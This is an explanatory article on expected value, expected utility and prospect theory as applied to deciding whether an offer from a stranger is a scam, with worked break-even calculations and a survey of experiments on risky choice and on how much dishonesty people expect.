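# Expected value, human choice and the judged probability of a scam

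## Expected value, expected utility and an offer that may be a scam

A person who receives an offer from a stranger, such as a prize that requires a small fee or a job that requires a deposit, usually has to decide before she can find out whether the offer is genuine. Decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they should, treats this as a bet. Accepting brings a gain if the offer is genuine and a loss if it is a scam, and refusing changes nothing. Her choice depends on the scam probability, meaning the probability she assigns to the offer being fraudulent, and on the rule she uses to combine it with the gain and the loss. The claim that people overestimate the chance of a scam concerns only the probability, whereas a refusal depends on both the probability and the rule.

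### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, an online essay on a puzzle in decision theory, gives the example of a fair coin flip that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. Its expected value is (0.5 × $6) + (0.5 × −$4) = $1. Declining is worth $0, so someone who maximises expected value takes the bet. No single flip pays $1, but over a long run of such bets the average result per bet settles close to it, which is one argument for going by expected value.

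That argument is weaker for a one-time bet that is large compared with what a person owns. Daniel Bernoulli discussed such a case in 1738, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells it. A lottery ticket has a 50% chance of paying 20,000 ducats and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper cannot. Bernoulli's explanation was that each extra ducat is worth less to a person the more ducats he already has.

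Expected utility takes this into account. It is the same sum with each payoff replaced by how much that payoff is worth to the person:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the payoffs, p₁, p₂ and so on their probabilities, and u the person's utility function. Expected value is the special case in which u(x) = x.

A utility function has to represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how they rank. Suppose the chance of rain is 60% and someone ranks a dry walk without an umbrella first, a dry walk with one second, and a soaking last. If those outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared with 4. There therefore has to be some way of measuring the differences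 in utility between outcomes.

### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in 1944, by looking at preferences between lotteries. If a traveller ranks Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale. The method works only if her preferences hang together, and the axioms spell out what that requires. In plain words, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), they are:

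- Completeness: for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when both come mixed with the same chance of the same third thing. Someone who prefers a train ticket to a concert ticket should also prefer a 30% chance of the train ticket to a 30% chance of the concert ticket, if she gets the same mug whenever she misses out.

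The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone might willingly swap A for B and B for C, but prefer A to C enough to pay a dollar to swap back. After these three trades, she holds A again and is a dollar poorer, and the trader can start over. Such an agent is exploitable, meaning that a series of trades can take value from it because of how it decides.

Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing a street carries a small risk of death.

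The theorem shows that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. She doesn't have to do any arithmetic or care about money in any particular way. Someone who strongly dislikes financial risk can satisfy every axiom.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as they are in a lottery with numbered tickets, but an offer from a stranger comes without stated odds. Leonard Savage extended the approach to such cases in 1954, with a longer set of axioms under which a person's preferences determine both her utilities and her probabilities. To infer from someone's bets which of two events she thinks more likely, Savage had to assume that the size of the prize does not affect her judgement of likelihood. That assumption is harmless for a coin toss but awkward for scams, because the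 size of the prize in an unsolicited offer may be part of her evidence about whether the offer is genuine.

### Whether people should, and whether they do

"Expected utility theory" can refer to the normative claim that people should maximise expected utility or the descriptive claim that they do. Most evidence about behaviour counts against the descriptive claim. For example, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues predicted choices between gambles better once they stopped assuming that people maximise expected utility. This evidence does not settle what people should do, because people can make mistakes.

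The normative claim also has critics. Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but four kinds of case have produced rival theories: unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. At least two of these matter for scams. A person may have only a vague range in mind for the probability that an email is fraudulent. And if value has no upper limit, a liar can promise enough to outweigh almost any doubt, as in the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

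### The offer as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman set out the basic model in a 1981–82 lecture, *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. In one of his cases, a London merchant banker committed £200,000 on a Friday afternoon to free a Norwegian client's ship from an Amsterdam yard, on the strength of a telephone call and without a contract. Coleman argued that the banker, like any bettor, faced a possible loss, a possible gain and a chance of winning. Someone who is neutral about risk should place trust when the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing is greater than the possible loss divided by the possible gain.

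For an offer that may be a scam, let G be the gain if it is genuine (after any fee), L the loss if it is a scam, and s the scam probability. The chance of winning is then 1 − s. Accepting has the expected value

(1 − s)·G − s·L

and refusing has the value 0. Accepting is better when (1 − s)·G > s·L. Adding s·G to both sides gives G > s·(G + L), and so the rule is:

accept if s < G/(G + L).

The quantity on the right is the break-even scam probability, the value of s at which accepting and refusing have equal expected value.

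An offer that brings $1,000 if genuine and costs $50 if it is a scam breaks even when the probability of a scam is 1,000/1,050, or 95.2%. Someone who is 90% sure that the offer is a scam should still accept it if she maximises expected value, because her average gain is 0.1 × $1,000 − 0.9 × $50 = $55. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains of the same size, the $50 counts as $100 and the break-even probability falls to 1,000/1,100, or 90.9%.

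| Gain if genuine (G) | Loss if a scam (L) | Break-even scam probability | With losses counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| $50 | $1,000 | 4.8% | 2.4% |

Only the ratio of gain to loss matters, and it varies widely. The London banker was near the bottom of the table. If the client's future business was worth £10,000 to the bank (an invented figure, since Coleman notes that the banker could not calculate it precisely), he needed to judge the chance of default to be below 4.8%.

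The formula's result is also reliable only if the value of L is accurate. A fraudster who asks for a $50 fee by card may want the card number, in which case the loss is whatever the account holds. A person who refuses because she suspects this may be reasoning well, even if $50 is the only sum mentioned.

Coleman also concluded that information is worth seeking when it can move the estimate well above or below the break-even point, so a person whose s is close to that point has the most reason to make a phone call before she answers.

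### What a refusal reveals

Suppose that 93% of offers like the $1,000 one are scams, and that four people each turn one down. The first maximises expected value and refuses because she overestimates the figure at 97%. The second correctly believes it is 93% but counts losses double, so his break-even is 90.9%. The third also believes 93% and gives every dollar gained or lost the same weight, but would pay $50 to avoid the experience of being cheated. That adds $50 to the loss from a scam, so the break-even is again 90.9%. The fourth believes 93% and has only $60. If his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, a common assumption in economics, his break-even is about 62%. With $10,000, it would be 95.0%.

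An observer who sees only the four refusals and assumes that everyone maximises expected value would conclude that all four people put the chance of a scam above 95.2%, and would be wrong about three of them. Acceptance is just as hard to interpret, since a person can accept this offer while thinking it is very probably a scam.

Experiments suggest that people dislike being cheated, though their interpretation is disputed. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reports games played by students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. A player could take 10 points for certain or leave the outcome to a second player, who could either give both of them 15 or keep 22 and leave the first with 8. In a comparison version, a chance device picked between the same two outcomes. The researchers asked players how high the probability of the good outcome would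 have to be before they would give up the certain 10 points, rather than what they expected to happen.

Relative to the certain 10, the gamble offers a gain of 5 or a loss of 2, so someone maximising expected value would tolerate up to a 71% chance of the bad outcome. On average, players tolerated about 60% when a chance device decided and about 45% when a person did. The gap was 22 points in the United States and was not statistically significant in Brazil or China. Bohnet and colleagues attributed it to betrayal aversion, which is people's dislike of being let down by someone, apart from the loss of money.

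Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, dispute this. Players in the original design named their threshold before they learned the actual rate of trustworthiness, and people often treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker controlled for this and found no betrayal aversion. Instead, players became less sensitive to differences in likelihood when the outcome depended on another person's trustworthiness. They leaned towards chance when a good outcome was likely and towards the other person when it was unlikely. If that carries over to scams, people would be somewhat more willing, rather than less, to gamble on a long-shot offer. However, *What you don’t know won’t hurt you*, a laboratory study with another design, reports substantial betrayal aversion, so the question is open. On either account, people's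 choices in these games reflect something besides how trustworthy they think others are.

The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so a researcher has to assume people's preferences to infer their beliefs from their choices, or assume their beliefs to infer their preferences. He proposed asking people directly for their probabilities. In *Trust as a decision under ambiguity* (2018), Li, Turmunkh and Wakker measured beliefs in trust games separately from attitudes to unknown odds, and found that ordinary survey questions about trust do capture belief in other people's trustworthiness. Stated probabilities are therefore much better evidence than refusals for judging whether people overestimate the chance of a scam.

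### What counts as an overestimate

The right comparison for a stated probability of a scam is the base rate, the actual share of scams among offers of that kind. The outcome of one offer is not enough to judge the estimate. A person who said 90% and then learned that the offer was genuine may still have judged well, because one in ten such offers should be genuine.

A person's judged probability that an offer is a scam should be compared with the share of scams among offers with the same visible cues. Suppose that 930 of 1,000 offers are scams, and that 50 of the 1,000 came with a recommendation from someone the recipient knows. If 15 of those 50 are scams, the base rate is 93% for all the offers but 30% for the recommended ones. Someone who answers 93% about a recommended offer greatly overestimates the probability, although 93% would be correct for an offer drawn at random from the 1,000.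 The comparison should exclude cues the person cannot see, such as the sender's criminal record.

Bohnet and colleagues could easily measure the base rate in the laboratory by counting how many second players chose to be trustworthy. To measure the base rate of scams outside the laboratory, someone has to find a representative set of offers and establish which were fraudulent. Victims' reports are not enough, because they leave out genuine offers and scams that people ignored.

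A false alarm is a genuine offer treated as a scam, and it costs the person G. A miss is a scam treated as genuine, and it costs her L. If she becomes more cautious without getting better at telling the offers apart, she will have fewer misses but more false alarms. Whether that leaves her better off depends on G and L as well as on how often each mistake occurs. If 70 of 1,000 offers are genuine and worth $1,000 each, and the other 930 are scams that take $50 each, a person who refuses every offer makes 70 false alarms and no misses, so she is right 93% of the time. A person who accepts every offer is wrong 930 times, but she collects $70,000 from the genuine offers, loses $46,500 to the scams, and ends up $23,500 ahead.

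## How far human choices depart from expected utility

The break-even formula assumes that people maximise expected value. Researchers usually test this by asking participants to choose between two gambles, with every payoff and probability stated. Participants don't have to estimate anything, so their choices show how they combine this information.

### Pairs of choices that no utility function fits

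One well-known problem consists of two choices:

- Choice 1: $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000.
- Choice 2: a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000.

Most people take the certain $3,000 in choice 1 and the 20% chance of $4,000 in choice 2. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that 80% of their respondents had this preference in choice 1 and 65% in choice 2. This is called the "common-ratio problem" because dividing both probabilities in choice 1 by four gives choice 2.

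No utility function can produce this pair of answers. Utility has no natural zero point, so let u(0) = 0. Taking the certain $3,000 in choice 1 means that

u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000)

and taking the chance of $4,000 in choice 2 means that

0.2·u(4,000) > 0.25·u(3,000).

Multiplying both sides of the last line by four gives 0.8·u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the line above it. The contradiction holds however much someone dislikes risk. A very cautious person should choose the $3,000 option both times, and someone who maximises expected value should choose the $4,000 option both times, because its expected value is higher in each choice ($3,200 against $3,000, then $800 against $750). People who switch violate the independence axiom, because choice 2 is choice 1 with a 75% chance of getting nothing added to both options.

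The French economist Maurice Allais had published a similar problem in 1953. In the usual dollar version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million and then the 10% chance of $5 million. These choices are inconsistent with expected utility, because the first requires 0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) and the second requires the reverse. In both problems, people give up a lot to make a nearly certain gain certain, but much less for a similar improvement in a small chance.

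### Aversion to small risks

Expected utility also explains choices about small bets poorly. Many people would turn down a coin flip that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails. The traditional explanation, from Bernoulli, is that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this can't be the main reason, because people would then be absurdly cautious about larger bets.

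Suppose that someone would turn down this coin flip however rich or poor she was, and only because extra dollars are worth less to her. Then the $110 just above her current wealth is worth no more to her than the $100 just below it. A dollar at the top of that $210 range is therefore worth at most 100/110, or 91%, of a dollar at the bottom. The same is true at every level of wealth, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least 9% for every $210 she gains. At that rate, even an unlimited prize is worth no more to her than

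210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

times what one dollar is worth to her now. Going down, each dollar is worth more than the last, and a loss of $1,680 costs her about 2,400 times that amount. She would therefore have to refuse a coin flip between losing $1,680 and winning a billion dollars. Rabin's tighter calculation reduces the loss to $1,000.

Almost nobody is that cautious, so something other than the declining value of money must explain why people refuse small bets. The declining value of money also makes little difference when a possible scam asks for a small fee. In the earlier example of an offer that brings $1,000 or costs $50, logarithmic utility lowered the break-even scam probability only from 95.2% to 95.0% for someone with $10,000.

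### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose, and revised it in 1992. It changes expected utility in two ways. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than as levels of total wealth. They also give each probability a weight that can be larger or smaller than the probability itself, which is known as probability weighting.

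With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of a gain or loss of x dollars is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion: losing a sum hurts 2.25 times as much as gaining it pleases. The weight given to a probability p is

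w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With γ = 0.61, the weights are:

| Stated probability of a gain | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 18.6% |
| 20% | 26.1% |
| 25% | 29.1% |
| 80% | 60.7% |
| 90% | 71.2% |
| 99% | 91.2% |

These weights reproduce the common-ratio pattern. $4,000 is worth 1.29 times as much as $3,000 under the value function. Lowering the probability from 100% to 80% reduces the weight from 1 to 0.607, so an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1.29 = 0.78 times as much as a certain $3,000. Lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight only from 0.291 to 0.261, so a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth about 1.16 times as much as a 25% chance of $3,000.

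The weights also imply what psychologists call the fourfold pattern. People gamble on unlikely gains, as with lottery tickets, and pay to avoid unlikely losses, as with insurance. They avoid risk when gains are likely, but gamble to escape likely losses.

### What prospect theory implies for an offer

Prospect theory has its own break-even scam probability. Suppose that someone knows the scam probability s and treats refusing as her reference point. She accepts an offer with gain G and loss L if

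w(1 − s)·v(G) + w(s)·v(−L) > 0

with the weight for gains in the first term and the weight for losses in the second. Solving this with the 1992 values for the offers in the previous section gives:

| Gain if genuine | Loss if a scam | Break-even, expected value | Break-even, prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 50.0% | 21% |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | 16.7% | 3.5% |
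| $50 | $1,000 | 4.8% | 0.6% |

For the long-shot offer in the top row, the two theories give almost the same result. Loss aversion makes the person more cautious, but she also gives too much weight to the small chance that the offer is genuine, and the two effects nearly cancel out. In the bottom row, both effects make her more cautious, because she gives too much weight to the small chance of losing $1,000 and counts the loss more than double. She therefore refuses unless the scam probability is below 0.6%.

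Loss aversion and probability weighting are therefore two more reasons why someone with accurate beliefs may refuse a favourable offer. The offer gains her $1,000 if it is genuine and loses her $5,000 if it is a scam. If she knows that the chance of a scam is 10%, accepting has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $400, but prospect theory predicts that she will refuse.

These thresholds come from typical values in one set of experiments, and people vary. The thresholds also depend heavily on the amount of probability weighting. Peterson and colleagues fitted a weighting function to a much wider range of gambles and found that people overweighted low and medium probabilities, but by much less than in most earlier work on prospect theory. With less weighting, the person would be less cautious about unlikely losses and less willing to gamble on unlikely gains.

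### Rare events, described and experienced

People overweight rare events mainly when someone tells them the probabilities. In experiments, Ralph Hertwig, Ido Erev and other psychologists found that when people instead learn about a gamble by drawing from it repeatedly and seeing what it pays, they often choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are.

Small samples explain part of the difference. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a large prize has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the prize. She may then treat the gamble as worthless even if her attitude to risk is ordinary.

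The same can happen with fraud. A shopper who has ordered from 20 unfamiliar online shops, each with a 2% chance of being fraudulent, has a 67% chance of never having been cheated. If she relies on her own experience, she may ignore a risk that she would take too seriously after reading a warning from her bank. The likely error therefore depends on where a person's information comes from.

### How often each theory predicts the choice

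The common-ratio and Allais problems prove that expected utility doesn't accurately describe how people choose. But researchers designed these problems to expose its failures, so measuring how often it fails takes a large and varied set of choices.

Peterson and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many problems as the largest earlier dataset contained. They paid participants according to one of their choices, picked at random. The researchers then trained neural networks (flexible statistical models that can learn almost any pattern) and restricted each network to what a particular kind of theory allows. This let them test the best possible version of a theory instead of one particular formula. From the most restricted to the least, the main classes were:

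- Expected utility: the network can learn any utility function, but it has to use the stated probabilities.
- Prospect theory: the network can also learn any weighting of the probabilities.
- Value-based theories: the network can combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but it has to value each gamble separately.
- Context-dependent theories: the network sees both gambles at once and has no restrictions, so the value of one gamble can depend on the other.

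The researchers tested each model on problems left out of its training data. Expected utility correctly predicted the option that most participants chose in 81.41% of these problems, prospect theory in 82.33% and the unrestricted network in 84.81%. Allowing the value of a gamble to depend on the alternative improved the predictions more than any other step.

Peterson and colleagues also built a simpler model that came close to the unrestricted network, at 84.15%. It switches between two utility functions, only one of which has loss aversion, and between two weighting functions, one of which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The payoffs largely determine which utility function it uses. The model's success suggests that people's attitude to losses varies from choice to choice.

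In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) applied symbolic regression to the same dataset, choices13k. This method automatically searches for formulas that predict the data well and are short enough to read. One formula, which always favours the gamble with the higher expected value, predicted the majority choice in 77.3% of the test problems. The search also found versions of expected utility and prospect theory that were almost as accurate as the neural networks.

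| Model | Majority choices predicted | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 50.4% | Hong and colleagues |
| Higher expected value | 77.3% | Hong and colleagues |
| Expected utility, short formula | 81.3% | Hong and colleagues |
| Expected utility, learned function | 81.41% | Peterson and colleagues |
| Prospect theory, learned functions | 82.33% | Peterson and colleagues |
| Prospect theory, short formula | 82.4% | Hong and colleagues |
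| Mixture of two utility and two weighting functions | 84.15% | Peterson and colleagues |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.81% | Peterson and colleagues |

The two studies used different test problems, so differences of a few tenths of a point between them aren't meaningful, but larger ones are. Expected value achieves 78% of the unrestricted network's improvement over guessing, and expected utility achieves about 90%.

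### Why expected utility is so close behind

Expected utility theory is only one percentage point behind prospect theory, despite its clear failures, mainly because the two theories usually predict the same choice. In about 16% of the gamble pairs in the full choices13k dataset, one option gives at least as high a chance as the other of reaching any given payoff, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it. In 58% of the pairs (including those 16%), every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would choose the same option.

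Only problems on which two theories predict different choices can show which theory predicts better. Suppose that expected utility and prospect theory disagree on 50 problems out of 1,000, and that prospect theory is right in 30 of those. Prospect theory is then one percentage point more accurate overall, although expected utility was wrong in 60% of the problems on which they disagreed. Even in the common-ratio problem, expected utility can predict one of the two majority choices correctly.

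The comparison also used a generous version of expected utility. It applied utility to the gains and losses in each gamble instead of to total wealth, and its learned utility function treated gains and losses differently. Both features are already part of prospect theory. Rabin argued against a stricter version, in which only total wealth matters.

No theory could predict the majority choice 100% of the time. The choices13k dataset records about 50 choices per problem. If people are evenly divided, the observed share choosing an option typically differs from the true share by about 7 percentage points through chance, so the majority choice is partly luck.

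### Noise in the choices13k data

The choices in this dataset are also noisier than those in laboratory experiments. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whereas an earlier dataset of the same design used students at two Israeli universities. The clearest difference is in problems where one option is better in the sense described above. For example, compare these two gambles:

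- Gamble A: a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96.
- Gamble B: a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96.

In some problems, one gamble gives at least as high a chance as the other of reaching any given amount. In 95% of these problems, the students chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time. For the online participants, the range was 62% to 97%.

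A neural network trained on the students' choices predicts the online choices poorly. Its error is higher than that of a network trained on the online data, but more than half of the difference disappears if one assumes that about 28% of the online participants guessed at random and that the rest chose less decisively than the students.

The noise weakens some conclusions from choices13k more than others. Random guessing moves the share choosing each option towards 50%, but it doesn't usually change which option most people prefer. The accuracy figures for majority choices are therefore fairly safe, and so is the finding that expected value predicts most of them. The ranking of the most flexible models is less secure, because a flexible model can fit the habits of inattentive participants as if they were features of human decision-making. For example, the mixture model of Peterson and colleagues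 assigns a fixed probability to choosing the clearly worse gamble, and that probability would likely be lower for the students. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main results with 1,000 new problems and new participants, but they also recruited those participants online.

### Predicting individuals

A model can predict what most people choose but still predict a particular person's choices poorly. *The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2022) compared 58 models of risky choice on 76,910 choices by 825 people, from 19 datasets. The researchers fitted each model to nine tenths of a person's choices and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every choice had been used for testing.

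For gambles that involved only gains, the best model mispredicted about 16% of choices on average. For gambles that could also bring a loss, the best model mispredicted about 29%. An offer that may be a scam is a gamble of the second kind. He and colleagues warn that the gap may be due to other differences between the datasets, such as how close the two gambles were in expected value.

He and colleagues conclude that the most useful component for prediction is converting payoffs into subjective values, which expected utility already does. Models that do this had average errors of 17% for gains and 32% for gambles with losses. Probability weighting also helped. Models with it were wrong 21% of the time for gains, compared with 30% for models without it, and 33% compared with 37% when losses were possible. These are averages over models that also differ in other ways, so they do not isolate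 the effect of a single component.

Two versions of prospect theory performed best on gambles with losses. But no model was best for most individuals, and combining the predictions of several models worked better than any single model. On gambles with losses, the best combination assigned more probability than the best single model to the choices made by 88% of participants. People seem to differ in how they choose as well as in how cautious they are.

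### Mistakes or preferences

None of this shows whether people who depart from expected utility are getting what they want. A person may refuse a good bet because she dislikes risk, or because she finds the bet hard to evaluate.

Random errors can make people appear to violate expected utility when their preferences don't. Suppose that everyone maximises expected utility but sometimes chooses by mistake, and that mistakes are more common when two options are close in utility. Dividing the probabilities in the common-ratio problem by four also divides the difference in utility by four. In a standard model of such errors, if 80% choose the safer option in choice 1, only 59% will choose it in choice 2. The share falls by 21 percentage points although nobody's preferences violate the independence axiom. But if everyone has the same preferences, such errors can't push the share below 50%, and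 in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment it did fall below 50%.

McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking people how large a payoff would make the two options in each pair equally attractive. Under expected utility, the answers for the two pairs should match. The researchers found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that this method is itself biased and has no predictive power under standard assumptions about expected utility. The size of the effect is therefore still in dispute.

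Khaw, Li and Woodford, in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, trace the anomalies to the way people process numbers. They propose that people's mental impressions of payoffs and probabilities are noisy, much like their impressions of brightness or distance. In their model, this noise explains both the caution about small bets that Rabin pointed out and the randomness in people's choices.

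The economist Ryan Oprea (2024) compared how people value lotteries with how they value riskless versions he calls mirrors. If a lottery gives a 10% chance of $25, its mirror pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. Nobody can be risk-averse about a mirror, yet people misjudged the value of mirrors in much the same way as the value of lotteries, often to the same degree. The fourfold pattern and loss aversion both appeared with mirrors too. Oprea concluded that many of the anomalies are mistakes people make because lotteries are complicated, and don't reflect their preferences, by which he means what is good for them by their own standards. His claim is about why people choose as they do, so prospect theory could still predict their choices correctly.

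*Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, a reanalysis of his data, attributes the match between lotteries and mirrors to confusion about the task. It reports that the match came from the 75% of participants who made errors on the comprehension questions. Those participants also chose clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in previous studies. Some may have believed that the mirrors were lotteries.

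Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, examined the same issue in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Some tasks involved risk and others only resembled risky ones. Before choosing, participants in one version filled in a table of what each option would pay. In the risky tasks, they chose a safe option over a gamble about 75% of the time. In the riskless tasks, they chose the option that looked safe 53% of the time, close to the 50% that would have earned them the most. The common-ratio effect was 16 percentage points in the risky tasks and 5 in the riskless ones.

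In a follow-up experiment, participants filled in the table only after choosing, and the two kinds of task looked much more alike. The shares were 73% and 62%, and the common-ratio effects were 13 and 12 points. This supports the view that confusion produced much of the similarity that Oprea found. It also suggests that caution about risk is more than confusion, since it persisted when people had just worked out what they would be paid. However, Bernheim and colleagues found that checking people's understanding missed a substantial share of the plain errors in the riskless tasks, so it may miss errors in the risky ones too.

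Another approach is to show people their own inconsistencies. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students about hypothetical retirement investments, pointed out answers that conflicted with the axioms, and let the students reconsider. On average, the revised answers fitted almost all of the axioms better. Some of the original departures were apparently mistakes that the students wanted to correct, although some students may have changed an answer just because a researcher had questioned it.

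The evidence best fits a mixture of causes. Some violations of expected utility shrink when people understand the task or reconsider their choices, but risk aversion largely remains. Refusing a favourable offer that might be a scam is therefore not necessarily an error, even if the person judges the probability of a scam correctly.

### How rough the approximation is

Expected value is a rough approximation of human choice. It predicts the majority's choice in about 77% of varied gambles, compared with 50% for guessing and about 85% for the best model. In the results of Hong and colleagues, the typical error in predicting the share of people who choose an option is about 22 percentage points for a constant guess, 16 for expected value, 15 for expected utility and 14 for prospect theory. Most of the improvement over a constant guess comes from using expected value.

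Expected value could predict most choices between gambles well and still be far off for particular offers. In the earlier table, the break-even probabilities from prospect theory and expected value were close for risking $50 to gain $1,000, but differed by a factor of about eight for risking $1,000 to gain $50. The second offer might be a small discount from an unknown seller who wants a large payment in advance.

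These figures also depend on people seeing the probabilities. In Hong and colleagues' main experiment, participants had to work out part of the risk themselves. Each played a supplier who could aim a promotion at one of two customers. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11% or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Each sale earned the same amount, so promoting to B had the higher expected value.

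Participants tended to choose the customer whose chance would rise more, as maximising expected value requires. But they were also drawn to the customer with the higher chance after the promotion, who in this problem is A. A rule based only on that final chance predicted 88% of the majority choices. Expected utility did equally well when the researchers applied it to the full distribution of sales, but few people could have calculated that distribution in their heads, so a formula can predict choices without describing how people reach them. Showing participants the full distribution changed their choices but did not increase their earnings.

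Even these participants knew each customer's chance of buying. Someone who receives an offer from a stranger has to judge for herself how likely the stranger is to be lying. An error in that judgement would add to the departures described here, and experiments with stated probabilities cannot detect it.

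## How much dishonesty people expect, and how much there is

Several research teams have given people a chance to cheat, counted how many took it, and asked participants to guess that number. In most of these experiments, people expected more cheating than there was. The cheats were ordinary volunteers, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people judge the probability of a scam. But the experiments compare people's stated beliefs with a measured rate, which is necessary to test whether people overestimate dishonesty.

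### Measuring lies without identifying liars

People may behave more honestly when someone could catch them, so researchers need to measure lying without exposing the liars. In one common method, a die-guessing task, each participant silently picks a number from one to six, sees a die roll, and reports whether her number came up. Reporting a match can earn her a bonus. Only she knows what she picked, so nobody can prove that she lied.

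The group's answers still show how common lying was. If everyone is honest, about one in six people (16.7%) should report a match. If a share c of all participants falsely report one, the share r who report a match is

r = 1/6 + c

and so c = r − 1/6. Martuza (2024), in *Essays in Moral Decisions*, describes an experiment in which 41.8% of participants reported a match, so about 25.1% of them must have lied. People who had really guessed right had nothing to lie about. Among the other five sixths, the share who lied was 25.1/83.3, or about 30%.

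Luck makes the method slightly imprecise. In a group of 280 people, the share of genuine matches typically differs from one sixth by about two percentage points.

### Thirty-one comparisons

Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Hallgeir Sjåstad designed many of their experiments for other purposes, such as testing whether people cheat large businesses more readily than small ones. They also asked participants what percentage of others would cheat in the same situation. *Beliefs versus Reality* pools 31 comparisons between these estimates and the measured rates, with a total of 8,126 responses. On average, participants overestimated the share of people who would cheat by 13.6 percentage points. Of the participants, 63.5% overestimated it by five points or more, 25.4% underestimated it, and the remaining 11% were close.

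People's estimates varied widely. In a 2024 draft of the paper, a chapter of Martuza's dissertation, their standard deviation is over 20 points in every comparison. The average error of 13.6 points is therefore a poor guide to how far off a particular person will be, or even in which direction.

In many of the experiments, participants estimated how many people would report a match, so their answers did not separate lies from lucky guesses. Martuza and his colleagues therefore explained the arithmetic to a new group and asked how many people would report a match falsely. The average answer was 49.3%, about twice the actual 25.1%. These participants answered before they played, so they were not excusing a lie of their own. Across the experiments, people who had probably cheated were more likely to overestimate cheating, but those who had probably been honest also overestimated it, by a smaller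 amount.

The results were less uniform for shopping, which is closer to many scams. In one scenario, participants imagined that a self-checkout had charged them too little, and said whether they would leave without reporting it. Their estimates of what others would do were within three percentage points of the measured rate in three of the four comparisons, and about 10 points too high in the other. In a scenario about dishonestly returning goods to a shop, the estimates were 12 to 20 points too high. Martuza and his colleagues suggest that people judge shoppers more accurately because they know more about them. But the scenarios were hypothetical, so the measured rate is only what participants said they would do. If some of them would cheat but did not admit it, the true overestimate is smaller.

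All the participants were Americans recruited online. In *Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly*, Alper, Toribio-Florez and colleagues (2025) found that people in Turkey (706 participants), Canada (835) and South Africa (867) also overestimated their peers' dishonesty. People who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories overestimated it by more and also cheated more.

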